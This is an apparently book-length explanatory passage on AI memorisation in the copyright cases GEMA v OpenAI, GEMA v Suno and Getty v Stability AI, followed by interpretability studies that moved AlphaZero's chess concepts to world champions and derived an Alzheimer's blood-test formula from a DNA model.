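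Suno replied that such prompts narrow the range of songs the model can produce, and that general patterns explain any remaining similarity. GEMA answered that lyrics determine only which syllables are stressed. GEMA seems right about whole songs, since many tunes can fit the same words, but the words and style might well determine a short rhythmic phrase.

GEMA also had to repeat its prompts, entering the same one 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan", 14 times for "Daddy Cool", 12 times for "Forever Young", 8 times for "Rasputin" and 4 times for "Mambo No. 5". Each prompt produces two recordings. GEMA said that it chose the most striking result for each song, but that the others infringed too.

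Picking the best of many tries can make a rare result look typical. If each recording has a probability $p$ of sounding very like the original, the chance of getting at least one such recording in $n$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each recording had a 1% chance ($p$) of being a close match, the 352 recordings of "Atemlos" would include at least one close match 97% of the time, and the eight recordings of "Mambo No. 5" only 8% of the time. So the chosen recordings can't show how often an ordinary user would get the song.

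Long matching melodies are better evidence that the model contains the music, because the chance of reproducing a long melody by accident is far below 1%. The court ruled out coincidence for that reason, according to its press release, which the German software company DATEV published. A control would strengthen this evidence. Someone could enter the lyrics of songs that were in the same styles but missing from the training data. If the model never produced anything close to their real tunes, the lyrics and style alone couldn't explain the matches.

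### When the words come out slightly different

ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time, and OpenAI argued that it merely strings together likely words. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the judges did not accept this as an objection.

GEMA's argument was that the variation arises after the model has finished its calculation. For each possible next token $i$, the model computes a score $z_i$. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

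$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, the randomness setting. The same weights and input always produce the same scores. A separate step, called decoding, then picks a token, often using random numbers. GEMA said that decoding is not part of the model and that OpenAI had chosen to make it random.

An example shows how much decoding can matter. Suppose a model has learned a 300-token lyric so well that, at a temperature of 1, the right token has a probability of 0.99 at every step and a single wrong token has the remaining 0.01.

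| Temperature | Probability of the right token at each step | Chance of reciting the whole lyric perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9999 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.909 | about 3 in 10 trillion |

At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most likely token, so it would recite the lyric perfectly every time. Raising the temperature to 2 doesn't change the weights, and about nine tokens in ten would still be right, provided that one mistake didn't throw off the words after it. Small errors in the output therefore don't show that the model lacks the lyric, and a court that looked only for perfect recitals could reach opposite conclusions about the same weights.

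This supports GEMA's view, though decoding can sometimes supply information itself. Someone who already had the lyric could search through an enormous number of random outputs until one matched, and much of the information would then have come from the search. The probability the model gives the lyric is a better guide than a single match. In the example, the model gives the full lyric a 5% chance at a temperature of 1. If it had never seen the lyric and gave the right token an average probability of 0.1, the chance would be around $10^{-300}$. LG München I notes in the OpenAI judgment that researchers can use measures based on such probabilities to detect memorised text even without access to the training data.

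### An infringing copy that never held a copy

Getty originally accused Stability AI of scraping millions of Getty's pictures from the web to train Stable Diffusion. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) describes a much narrower case by the end of the trial. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It had also dropped its claim about copied pictures in the outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the examples.

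Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on a rule against importing an "infringing copy" into the UK. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty accepted that the weights contain no copies of its pictures. It argued that the weights were still an infringing copy because training had involved copying the pictures onto servers, which would have been unlawful in the UK.

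Stability replied that an "article" has to be a physical object and that an infringing copy has to contain a copy at some point. The judge disagreed with the first point, since people now store files in the cloud and the law was meant to protect authors against electronic copying too, but agreed that an infringing copy must be a copy.

The main precedent was *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about a memory chip that held copied data for a fraction of a second. The chip was an infringing copy only while it held that data. Stable Diffusion's weights were never an infringing copy. Training on the pictures had changed them, but the judge found that they were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

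### A file too small for its pictures

Professor Brox, one of the technical experts, gave evidence comparing the size of Stable Diffusion's weights with that of LAION-5B, a data set used to train it. The data set takes up about 220 terabytes. The weights of versions 1.1 to 1.4 fit in a file of 3.44 gigabytes, about 64,000 times smaller.

If the data set has about five billion images, as its name suggests, each image takes up an average of 44 kilobytes. Each image's share of the weights is

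$$\frac{3.44 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes}}{5 \times 10^{9}\ \text{images}} \approx 0.7\ \text{bytes} \approx 5.5\ \text{bits}$$

A bit is a single yes-or-no choice, so 5.5 bits can distinguish about $2^{5.5}$, or 45, possibilities. That might be enough to label a picture as a beach or a wedding, but it can't record what the picture looks like. A better encoding can't avoid this limit for the collection as a whole, because a file of $N$ bits has only $2^N$ possible states and so can distinguish at most $2^N$ collections. The real capacity is even lower, because training packs information into weights less tightly than a compression program packs it into a file, and the same weights also have to hold everything the model needs to draw new pictures.

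The calculation shows that the file can't store every training picture, but it could still store some, because the space needn't be divided equally among them. At 44 kilobytes each, a thousand photographs would take up 1.3% of the file. The experts in the Getty case agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones in its training data, as well as images partly derived from them.

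The size argument is weaker still for song lyrics. Nine lyrics of 300 words each take up roughly 16 kilobytes as plain text. Even a small language model, with a billion weights of two bytes each, is more than 100,000 times as large, so its size doesn't show that it lacks room for nine songs.

### Patterns that are also works

Repetition seems to explain much of what a model keeps. Each training step adjusts the weights using the average slope for a batch of examples, so one picture has only a small effect, and other pictures in the batch may counteract it. The effects add up when many pictures share something general, such as the way light falls on a face, or when the same picture appears many times.

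According to the technical account that both sides accepted, the main cause of memorisation is presumably duplication, either because the data contain many copies of an item or because the developer trains for too many passes. Duplication acts together with unusual patterns that the network can't easily represent along with the rest of the data. A network can generalise and memorise at once, using most of its weights for general patterns and some for individual items. The small network that learned to add did both for thousands of passes. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, and LG München I similarly explains that a model may reproduce a text for this reason.

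Early versions of Stable Diffusion also learned to draw Getty's watermark, because many of their training pictures had it printed across them. When Getty prompted version 1.2 with "Obama, news photo", the picture had two badly distorted watermarks. Getty won part of its trade mark claim over such images. Before training version 2, the developers filtered the data to remove watermarked pictures. In its tests, Getty could not get that version to produce the watermark of iStock, one of its brands. The judge took this as a sign that the filter had at least partly worked.

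The developers in all three cases said that their models learn patterns, implying that they don't keep works. That may accurately describe the training, but a learned pattern can also be a work. The watermark is a pattern found across many pictures, and it is also a specific design that belongs to someone. Similarly, somebody's song lyric becomes a pattern in the training data when it appears on hundreds of web pages.

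### Learning from a work and keeping it

European law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. GEMA had reserved it on its website. The Munich judges held that the exception covers copying works to assemble a training set, but not the copies that end up in the model. Text and data mining evaluates information such as rules of syntax and relations between words, and in the judges' view, absorbing an entire lyric into the parameters went beyond that.

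In the Suno case, the judges made a similar distinction between taking information from the training data and taking over its content. They also applied the distinction to training in the United States, where Suno had bypassed a technical barrier to downloading and copied recordings from YouTube. US law permits some unlicensed copying as "fair use", but the judges decided that this didn't protect Suno, because the songs reappeared in its outputs. They contrasted the case with *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, in which American courts found that training language models on books was fair use. Users of those models had received no substantial part of the books.

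On this reasoning, memorisation can make the training unlawful, as well as the outputs. This is awkward for developers, because they have to copy works for training before anyone can test what the finished model has memorised.

### Must a copy have an address?

The rulings address different questions, although they appear to conflict directly over whether weights can contain a work. The High Court didn't have to answer some of the questions that decided the Munich cases.

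| Question | Munich Regional Court I | High Court |
|---|---|---|
| Must someone be able to point to the copy inside the weights? | No | Not decided, but the weights must have contained a copy at some point |
| Is it enough that simple prompts bring the work out? | Yes, if coincidence is ruled out | Not decided, because Getty had no evidence that the model had memorised any of its works |
| Does it matter that decoding adds randomness? | No | The question did not arise |

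Lawyers disagree about how much the two courts' approaches differ. Taylor Wessing considers them comparable and attributes the different results to the evidence, while Mondaq (2026) sees the Munich court as using a different concept of a copy. The evidence explains much of the difference, since GEMA produced the works from the model and Getty did not claim that the model held any. But the technical descriptions were similar. The experts in London agreed that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images, and LG München I accepted that Suno's model doesn't contain audio files as such but still found copies. Nobody knows how the High Court would have ruled on a photograph that Stable Diffusion could reproduce.

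The Munich court's refusal to make claimants locate a lyric in the weights makes sense, since researchers usually can't trace even a single fact, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, to one place in them. Under such a requirement, claimants could probably never prove copying, even against a model that recited whole novels.

TechnoLlama's blog post *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* accepts that models can reproduce some of their training data, but disagrees with calling this "storage". OpenAI went further when it appealed, saying that the ruling misunderstands how AI models work because they don't store copies that anyone can simply retrieve, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). That may be true of nearly everything in the training data, but it is hard to reconcile with the nine songs whose lyrics GEMA's lawyers retrieved,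 with some changes, by asking for them.

None of the three rulings is final. OpenAI's appeal was still undecided at the end of July 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno*. *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that a High Court judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" because of its "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models. The Court of Appeal hearing was due in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty still argues that an infringing copy needn't contain a copy of the work, so the appeal may not settle what counts as memorisation.

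The Munich court saw no need to refer the OpenAI case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, but noted that a Hungarian case pending there, C-250/25, would clarify the same rules. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright.

### When nothing comes out

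If a model outputs a lyric, that is strong evidence that the lyric is in its weights, but failure to output it is much weaker evidence that the lyric isn't there. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, an expert used prompts designed to make Meta's Llama models reproduce the authors' books, and never got more than fifty words and punctuation marks. But Meta had trained the models further to stop them from memorising and outputting certain text. After such training, a model may still contain the information needed to reproduce a passage, and a different prompt might bring it out.

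Filters don't change the weights either. Stability blocked the prompts that had produced Getty's examples, which largely gave Getty what it wanted from its claim about outputs but left the weights as they were. GEMA likewise argued that Suno's safeguards dealt only with the product's outputs, not with what the model had memorised.

The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in ChatGPT's answers and, separately, in the models themselves. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000. A filter might satisfy the first order, but it would leave the lyrics in the weights. To comply with the second, OpenAI would have to change the weights, withdraw them, or obtain permission. If it changed them, it would need to check that no other wording of a prompt still produced the lyrics.

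### Names and birthdays

European data protection authorities also disagree about whether a model contains the personal data it was trained on. If it does, a person's right to have their data corrected or erased could apply to the weights as well as to the training files and the chatbot's answers.

The Munich court's test would be harder to apply to birthdays, because it depends on works being too long to reproduce by chance. A model with no information about anyone would guess about one birthday in 365 correctly, so a single correct answer proves little. A size comparison doesn't help, since a date takes up only a few bytes. Investigators would have to ask about many people, word the questions in several ways, and check whether the model gives the right dates far more often, or with far higher probability, than chance would predict.

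## Chess concepts and an Alzheimer's blood test: moving knowledge from networks to people

Song lyrics and birthdays end up in a model's weights because people had already written them down, but a network can also learn something that nobody knew. Sharkey and colleagues point out that when an AI system outperforms human-designed tools in a scientific field, it probably represents something about the world that people haven't yet discovered. They ask, for example, what biologists could learn about protein folding from networks that predict the shapes of proteins. This use of interpretability is sometimes called "microscope AI" because researchers look into the network to learn about the world.

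Two projects have tried to pass such knowledge on to people. In one, researchers taught world champions ideas taken from a chess program. In the other, researchers studied a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood and derived a formula short enough to fit on an index card.

### A chess program without human teachers

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. The search uses these numbers to explore continuations and selects the line that looks best for the side to move.

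AlphaZero never trained on a human game, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many close matches between human chess concepts and the network's activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. The program's strength doesn't prove that such concepts exist, since a program can also win by calculating further ahead than a person can.

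As a first check, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In the layer that feeds the choice of move, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The positions themselves varied slightly less in AlphaZero's games, so greater variety on the board doesn't explain the difference. But an extra direction could just as easily be noise as a good idea, so the researchers still had to find out which ones were worth learning.

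### Finding a concept nobody has named

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it by a vector $v$, with one number for each activation in a layer. They score a position for the concept by multiplying each activation by its number and adding up the products. They admit that representing concepts this way is a strong assumption. The method will miss any concept that the network encodes in a more complicated way.

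The usual way to find such a vector is to collect positions that people have labelled with the concept, which is impossible when nobody knows what the concept is. The researchers used AlphaZero's own preferences instead. In each position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. If some concept motivates the preferred line, its score should be higher there than in a rejected line, move after move. The computer therefore looks for

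$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, $z_t^{-}$ is those after $t$ moves of a rejected one, and $T$ is the length of the line. $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $v$. Keeping that sum small pushes most of them to zero, so the concept depends on few activations. The problem is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, so the computer can't get stuck at a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall.

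A toy layer with three activations and two moves shows how this works. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as printed, so the example requires a lead of at least 1.

| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (2, 3, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 0) |
| After move 2 | (3, 1, 3) | (2, 2, 1) | (1, -1, 2) |

The second activation separates the two lines after move 1 but ranks them the wrong way round after move 2. The third helps only after move 2. A mixture of them, $v = (0, 0.5, 0.75)$, gives a lead of exactly 1 after both moves, and the sizes of its entries add up to 1.25. But $v = (1, 0, 0)$ gives the same lead with a total of only 1, so the computer picks the first activation alone. The real layers the researchers searched have 16,384 activations each.

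Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, the researchers reverse the inequality and look for a concept that the preferred line avoids. They also add rejected lines that branch off a few moves later, because each extra condition rules out more vectors that fit by accident.

They took their starting positions from AlphaZero's games, choosing those where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker. Any knowledge that separated the two versions had been learned late, so it was less likely to be elementary.

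### Two filters

Most of the resulting vectors were useless because they represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if another network could learn it and it seemed absent from human games.

To test whether a concept was teachable, they collected "prototypes", positions in which the same vector again separated the preferred line from a rejected one. The student was the latest version from partway through AlphaZero's training that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the finished program's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the others. For comparison, they trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

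This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The rest were quick to teach. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary self-play. Students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. Part of the gain must therefore have been general, and the prototypes may simply teach more than an average position does.

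For novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each vector from directions typical of AlphaZero's games, $u_i^a$, and again from the same number of directions typical of human games, $u_i^h$. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

A positive score means AlphaZero's directions rebuild the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

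The novelty score depends on what people play, which may differ from what they know. A grandmaster could understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it. Showing the positions to strong players and seeing whether they find the move gives better evidence of novelty.

### Four world champions

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and kept their scores anonymous. Each player got three or four concepts, with no overlap between players, and worked through three phases:

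1. The player solved four puzzles per concept without help.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

Chance decided which puzzles went into the first phase and which into the last. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
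|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper prints the last gain as 6%, which would fit 7 of 16.)

Together the players went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). At first, some of the best players alive missed AlphaZero's move three times out of four. That fits the claim that the ideas were new, though a puzzle can also be hard without containing anything new.

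Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for these results, which add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles. A cruder check ignores the size of the changes. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten concepts whose scores changed would show a gain about 5% of the time. The result is encouraging, but a fifth player could easily have changed it.

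A bigger weakness is that the study had no control group. The researchers compared student networks that learned from prototypes with ones that learned from random positions, but they made no similar comparison for people. The study therefore can't show whether the champions learned particular concepts or a general lesson, such as that the answer to these puzzles tends to be a quiet move that looks wrong. Schut and colleagues concede that such priming may explain part of the improvement, but they suspect it matters less for players who search for non-obvious ideas every day.

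World champions are scarce, but the four players could have served as their own controls. Each could have studied one set of concepts, then solved puzzles from that set and from a set they had not studied. If they had learned only something general, their scores on both sets would have risen about equally.

The study also did not measure whether the players' chess improved or whether they remembered the ideas a month later. Schut and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

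### Learning an idea without a rule

The players received a set of positions with AlphaZero's continuations. They saw no name or description for any concept, because the method doesn't produce one. Chess coaches also teach through example positions, by setting puzzles on a theme.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster playing White develops a bishop to e3, a natural move that follows the usual advice about controlling the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop past e3 to g5. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, nine points of material for six by the usual count. White stands better because the pawn move has exposed Black's king, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

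Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a modest queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice beside White's own king, which players normally avoid. The grandmaster who studied this concept described the preparation for the sacrifice as "not natural". This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before studying the concept and two of the four new ones afterwards.

Schut and colleagues try to describe what the puzzles have in common. They say, roughly, that White uses tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to gain long-term advantages, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They add that this may not fully capture the concept, and that the common element is perhaps not immediately clear. The description would fit many ordinary grandmaster games. The researchers also mapped how the vector relates to concepts that people have already named, and found links to gaining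 space on White's side and to recapturing material. These links help a little but aren't enough to work out what to play.

The student networks and the champions were taught in the same way, with chess positions and their answers. If the champions did learn the concepts, people now have this knowledge without anyone having put it into words. In Polanyi's account, medical students at the bedside learn the look of a disease in much the same way. Such knowledge is useful to the person who has it, but other people can't easily check it. If a champion later misapplied a concept, there would be no written version to help locate the mistake.

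### Reading the DNA in a blood sample

Chess players can learn from examples because they can see the pieces in a position, but nobody can look at millions of DNA fragments in the same way. When a network finds a pattern in data like that, people need the pattern stated explicitly.

Blood contains short fragments of DNA released by dying cells. Some of this DNA carries methyl groups, small chemical tags that help control which genes a cell uses. The pattern of tags differs between cell types, so researchers can use it to infer what type of cell a fragment came from. Prima Mente, a company that applies AI to neuroscience, trained Pleiades, a model with seven billion parameters, on DNA and its methylation. The training data had 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing one letter of DNA or the presence of a methyl group. Pleiades first learned to predict the next token, as a language model does,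 and then to reconstruct sequences.

To detect Alzheimer's disease, the company added a classifier that combines the model's vectors for single fragments into one vector for each selected region of the genome. It then combines those into one vector for the whole person and uses that to make a prediction. The training group had 81 people from an Oxford University study, about half of them diagnosed with Alzheimer's. Their samples yielded more than 30 billion fragments.

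Prima Mente could measure how well this worked but couldn't see what the prediction relied on, so it brought in Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and services. Thomas McGrath, one of the chess researchers, had moved to Goodfire by the time the AlphaZero study appeared. The two companies published the result in January 2026 in Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*.

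### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Goodfire began with probes, which are simple models that learn to predict a known property from a network's activations. If a probe can recover a fragment's length from the vector that Pleiades computes for that fragment, the vector must contain information about length. Probes on the last layer recovered length and methylation accurately, but were less accurate at recovering where in the genome a fragment came from.

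A successful probe shows that information is present, but the classifier may not use it. Researchers also have to decide in advance what to probe for, so a probe can't find a property that nobody has thought of.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to help with the second problem. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns to copy another network's activations after passing them through a bottleneck. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of features $f_i$, sets all but a few of them to zero, and rebuilds the vector from the rest:

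$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, each one tends to represent something that recurs in the data. The researchers then try to name a feature by looking at what activates it. Ameisen and colleagues used a closely related method to get the features with which they traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

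Goodfire used gradient attribution to see which features mattered for the diagnosis. In its usual form, this method multiplies a feature's activation by the rate at which the disease score changes with that activation. Nine features accounted for most of the classification performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most, since earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's. But fragment length also has a biological meaning. In a cell, DNA winds around clusters of protein, with about 147 letters of DNA around each cluster, or 167 counting the stretch to the next. When the researchers plotted the model's vectors for fragments of different lengths, the points formed a smooth U-shaped curve, with unusual bends near some of these lengths. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths for early detection. Goodfire says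 nobody had systematically tried this for Alzheimer's.

### From seven billion numbers to twelve

The researchers then tested whether fragment length could detect Alzheimer's without Pleiades. They defined seven measures, such as the average length and the share of fragments too short to fill a spool, and computed each one in 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features.

With so many candidate measures and only 81 people, some will separate patients from healthy people by luck. The researchers redrew the group at random 100 times and kept only the 11 measures that their selection procedure picked at least 90 times. This guards against measures that depend on one or two unusual people, but every redraw comes from the same 81, so it can't rule out a pattern that holds across the whole group by chance.

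The eleven measures went into a logistic regression, which does the same calculation as a single unit in the digit network and gives a probability of disease. Eleven weights and a constant define the whole classifier. As with PUFF's 55 rules for lung disease, a doctor can see every measure that affects the result and ask why it is there.

The formula is a new, much simpler model that the researchers built around a clue from Pleiades, not a translation of Pleiades itself. Findings about short fragments in cancer also guided their choice of measures. How closely the two models agree about individual patients is a separate question.

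### Results from 25 people

Goodfire tested the formula on 25 people from another study, OPTIMA, who differed from the first group mainly in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. Goodfire reported the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without the disease. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

| Measures in the classifier | AUROC | 95% interval |
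|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated mix of cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three types of measure, and only classifiers that used it did clearly better than guessing. But 25 people can form at most 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person, so the intervals are wide. For fragment length, true performance could be anywhere from nearly useless to nearly perfect. The interval for methylation reaches up to 0.79, so methylation could work just as well.

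Goodfire also ran its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, and it did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.51, interval 0.41 to 0.62). The companies take this as a sign that the pattern is specific to Alzheimer's rather than a general sign of neurodegeneration. That may be true, but the classifier could also have failed because it doesn't transfer to samples from another study, whatever the disease. Telling these explanations apart would require testing whether it detects Alzheimer's in samples collected in the same way as the Parkinson's ones.

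The existing tests will be hard to improve on. Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026) reports that the number of blood tests cleared for the disease in the United States rose from none to four between May 2025 and September 2026. These tests measure proteins, such as the forms of amyloid and tau measured by PrecivityAD2. According to WashU's *FDA clears blood test to aid evaluation for Alzheimer’s disease* (2026), PrecivityAD2 is more than 90% accurate at detecting amyloid disease. That figure isn't directly comparable with an AUROC for a clinical diagnosis. A DNA-based measure could still be useful if it added information that protein tests don't provide.

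### Two kinds of doubt

A champion who has learned one of AlphaZero's concepts can use it in a game but can't explain it to a colleague in a sentence. By contrast, anyone can copy the Alzheimer's formula in a minute and apply it correctly without understanding blood samples any better.

The two cases also differ in what is uncertain. Chess is a closed system with known rules, so researchers can test AlphaZero's moves by playing on from them, and the program's results leave little doubt that its ideas are usually good. It is less certain that the champions learned those ideas. In the blood-test case, people have clearly acquired a formula, but it is not known whether the formula has anything to do with Alzheimer's disease.

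In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that this connection to the world matters more than whether people can see inside a model. Sullivan starts with a fully transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling put two types of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin when fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own type. After enough moves, the coins separated into blocks. This shows how a city could become segregated without anyone wanting strict segregation, but it doesn't show that real cities became segregated this way. Researchers needed evidence about why people move house to show that, and they gathered some only years later.

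Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty. While it is high, a model can explain how something might come about but not how it does. Three neural networks extend the argument:

- One detects melanoma from photographs of skin. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so the link is strong.
- Deep Patient predicts diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. Its makers suspected that this was because routine check-ups include the test, so having had one reveals little. That suggests the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, so the link is weaker.
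- One guesses sexual orientation from pictures on dating sites. Its makers took it as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile photographs. Here the link is very weak.

Sullivan argues that all three models are equally opaque, yet they differ greatly in how much people can learn from them, so opacity can't explain the difference. Accuracy doesn't explain it either, since the dating-site network, given five pictures of each person, reached an AUROC of 0.91 for men, well above anything in the Alzheimer's table.

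### Disease or sample handling?

Goodfire lists the same problem as a limitation of the study. Interpretability can identify what drives a prediction, but fragment length might correlate with the disease or with how the researchers collected the data.

Suppose patients gave blood at a busy memory clinic and healthy volunteers gave it at a research centre, and the clinic's tubes waited longer for processing. White blood cells would keep dying in the waiting tubes and releasing long pieces of DNA, so the patients' samples would have a different mix of DNA lengths for a reason unrelated to their brains. A network that learned to recognise the delay would appear to recognise Alzheimer's.

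As a precaution against this, the researchers replaced each person's measurements with their ranks among the regions. If the average lengths in three regions are 160, 165 and 170, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3. A delay that adds four letters to all three doesn't change the ranks. But DNA from white blood cells might not affect every region equally. If it adds twelve letters to the first region only, the lengths become 172, 165 and 170, and the ranks change to 3, 1 and 2. Some of the regions in the formula come from immune cells, so an uneven effect is plausible.

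The second group of people offers better protection, since a quirk of one study won't necessarily recur in another. It would recur, though, if both studies handled patients' samples differently from volunteers' samples in similar ways. The Parkinson's check doesn't rule this out, because if that study handled all its samples alike, a formula that detected only handling would also have scored about 0.5.

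Laboratories could settle the matter with ordinary experiments. They could split one person's blood into several tubes, process them after different delays and check whether the score changes. They could also collect new samples from patients and volunteers in the same way, then have them processed in mixed order by staff who don't know which samples came from patients.

This case also shows a gap in Sullivan's argument. Sullivan is right that the missing evidence lies outside the model, but nobody knew which evidence to collect until Goodfire looked inside. Someone who assumed that Pleiades relied on methylation would have had little reason to worry about how delays affect fragment length. Sullivan does require some high-level knowledge of what a model responds to, and the nine features provide it.

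In a recent reply to Sullivan, *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) goes further and argues that the real obstacle to understanding is ignorance of the causes behind the patterns a model finds. Jensen calls this mechanism uncertainty. On this view, such models are like tide tables compiled from past tides, which give the time of high water but don't explain the moon's role. If a large study confirmed that fragment lengths change in Alzheimer's, the link would be secure and doctors could use the test, but nobody would yet know why the lengths change, which a company would also need to know to design a drug.

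The companies have a commercial interest in a positive answer. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* is a sales page that presents Prima Mente as a satisfied customer moving towards US regulatory approval. According to the page, experimental validation is under way and a publication is forthcoming. As of early December 2026, no validation of the fragment-length formula in a larger group appears to be public.

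Pleiades is already in use in a clinical study. According to the trade publication GEN, the study runs at 15 sites in the United Kingdom and is meant to help sort patients with suspected brain diseases. GEN reports that the model has a success rate of 89% at detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, or 97% when combined with protein tests. Those figures are for the full network, so the twelve-number formula can't be used to confirm them. A doctor who understood the formula perfectly still wouldn't know how Pleiades had reached its result for a particular patient.

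In a later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that the amount of outside evidence a model needs depends on how much harm its errors could do. A champion who has picked up a bad idea from AlphaZero can find out in a training game. A wrong result from a blood test could leave a healthy person fearing dementia, or delay treatment for someone who has it.

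## A support tool trained on customer chats: whose skill is in the weights?

AlphaZero learned its chess ideas without human examples, and researchers then tried to teach them to people. Some companies now use networks to pass skill between employees by training a language model on the work of their best staff and using it to advise the rest.

### Jobs that nobody could write down

For decades, a business could automate a task only if somebody could state the steps. Businesses automated bookkeeping and data entry, but much less of the work that calls for judgement, persuasion or manual dexterity. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor named this obstacle after Polanyi, because such work depends on tacit knowledge. Autor used it to explain why computers had replaced so much middle-income work while high- and low-paid jobs persisted.

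Machine learning avoids this obstacle because it needs examples rather than rules, as with the handwritten digits. A support agent who can't explain how to calm an angry customer may still do it regularly in writing, and the transcripts the employer keeps can be used as training examples.

This also changes what the expert has to agree to. PUFF's engineers needed many hours of a lung physiologist's time, and the physiologist could have refused. Support agents supply their skill by doing their normal work on a recorded channel.

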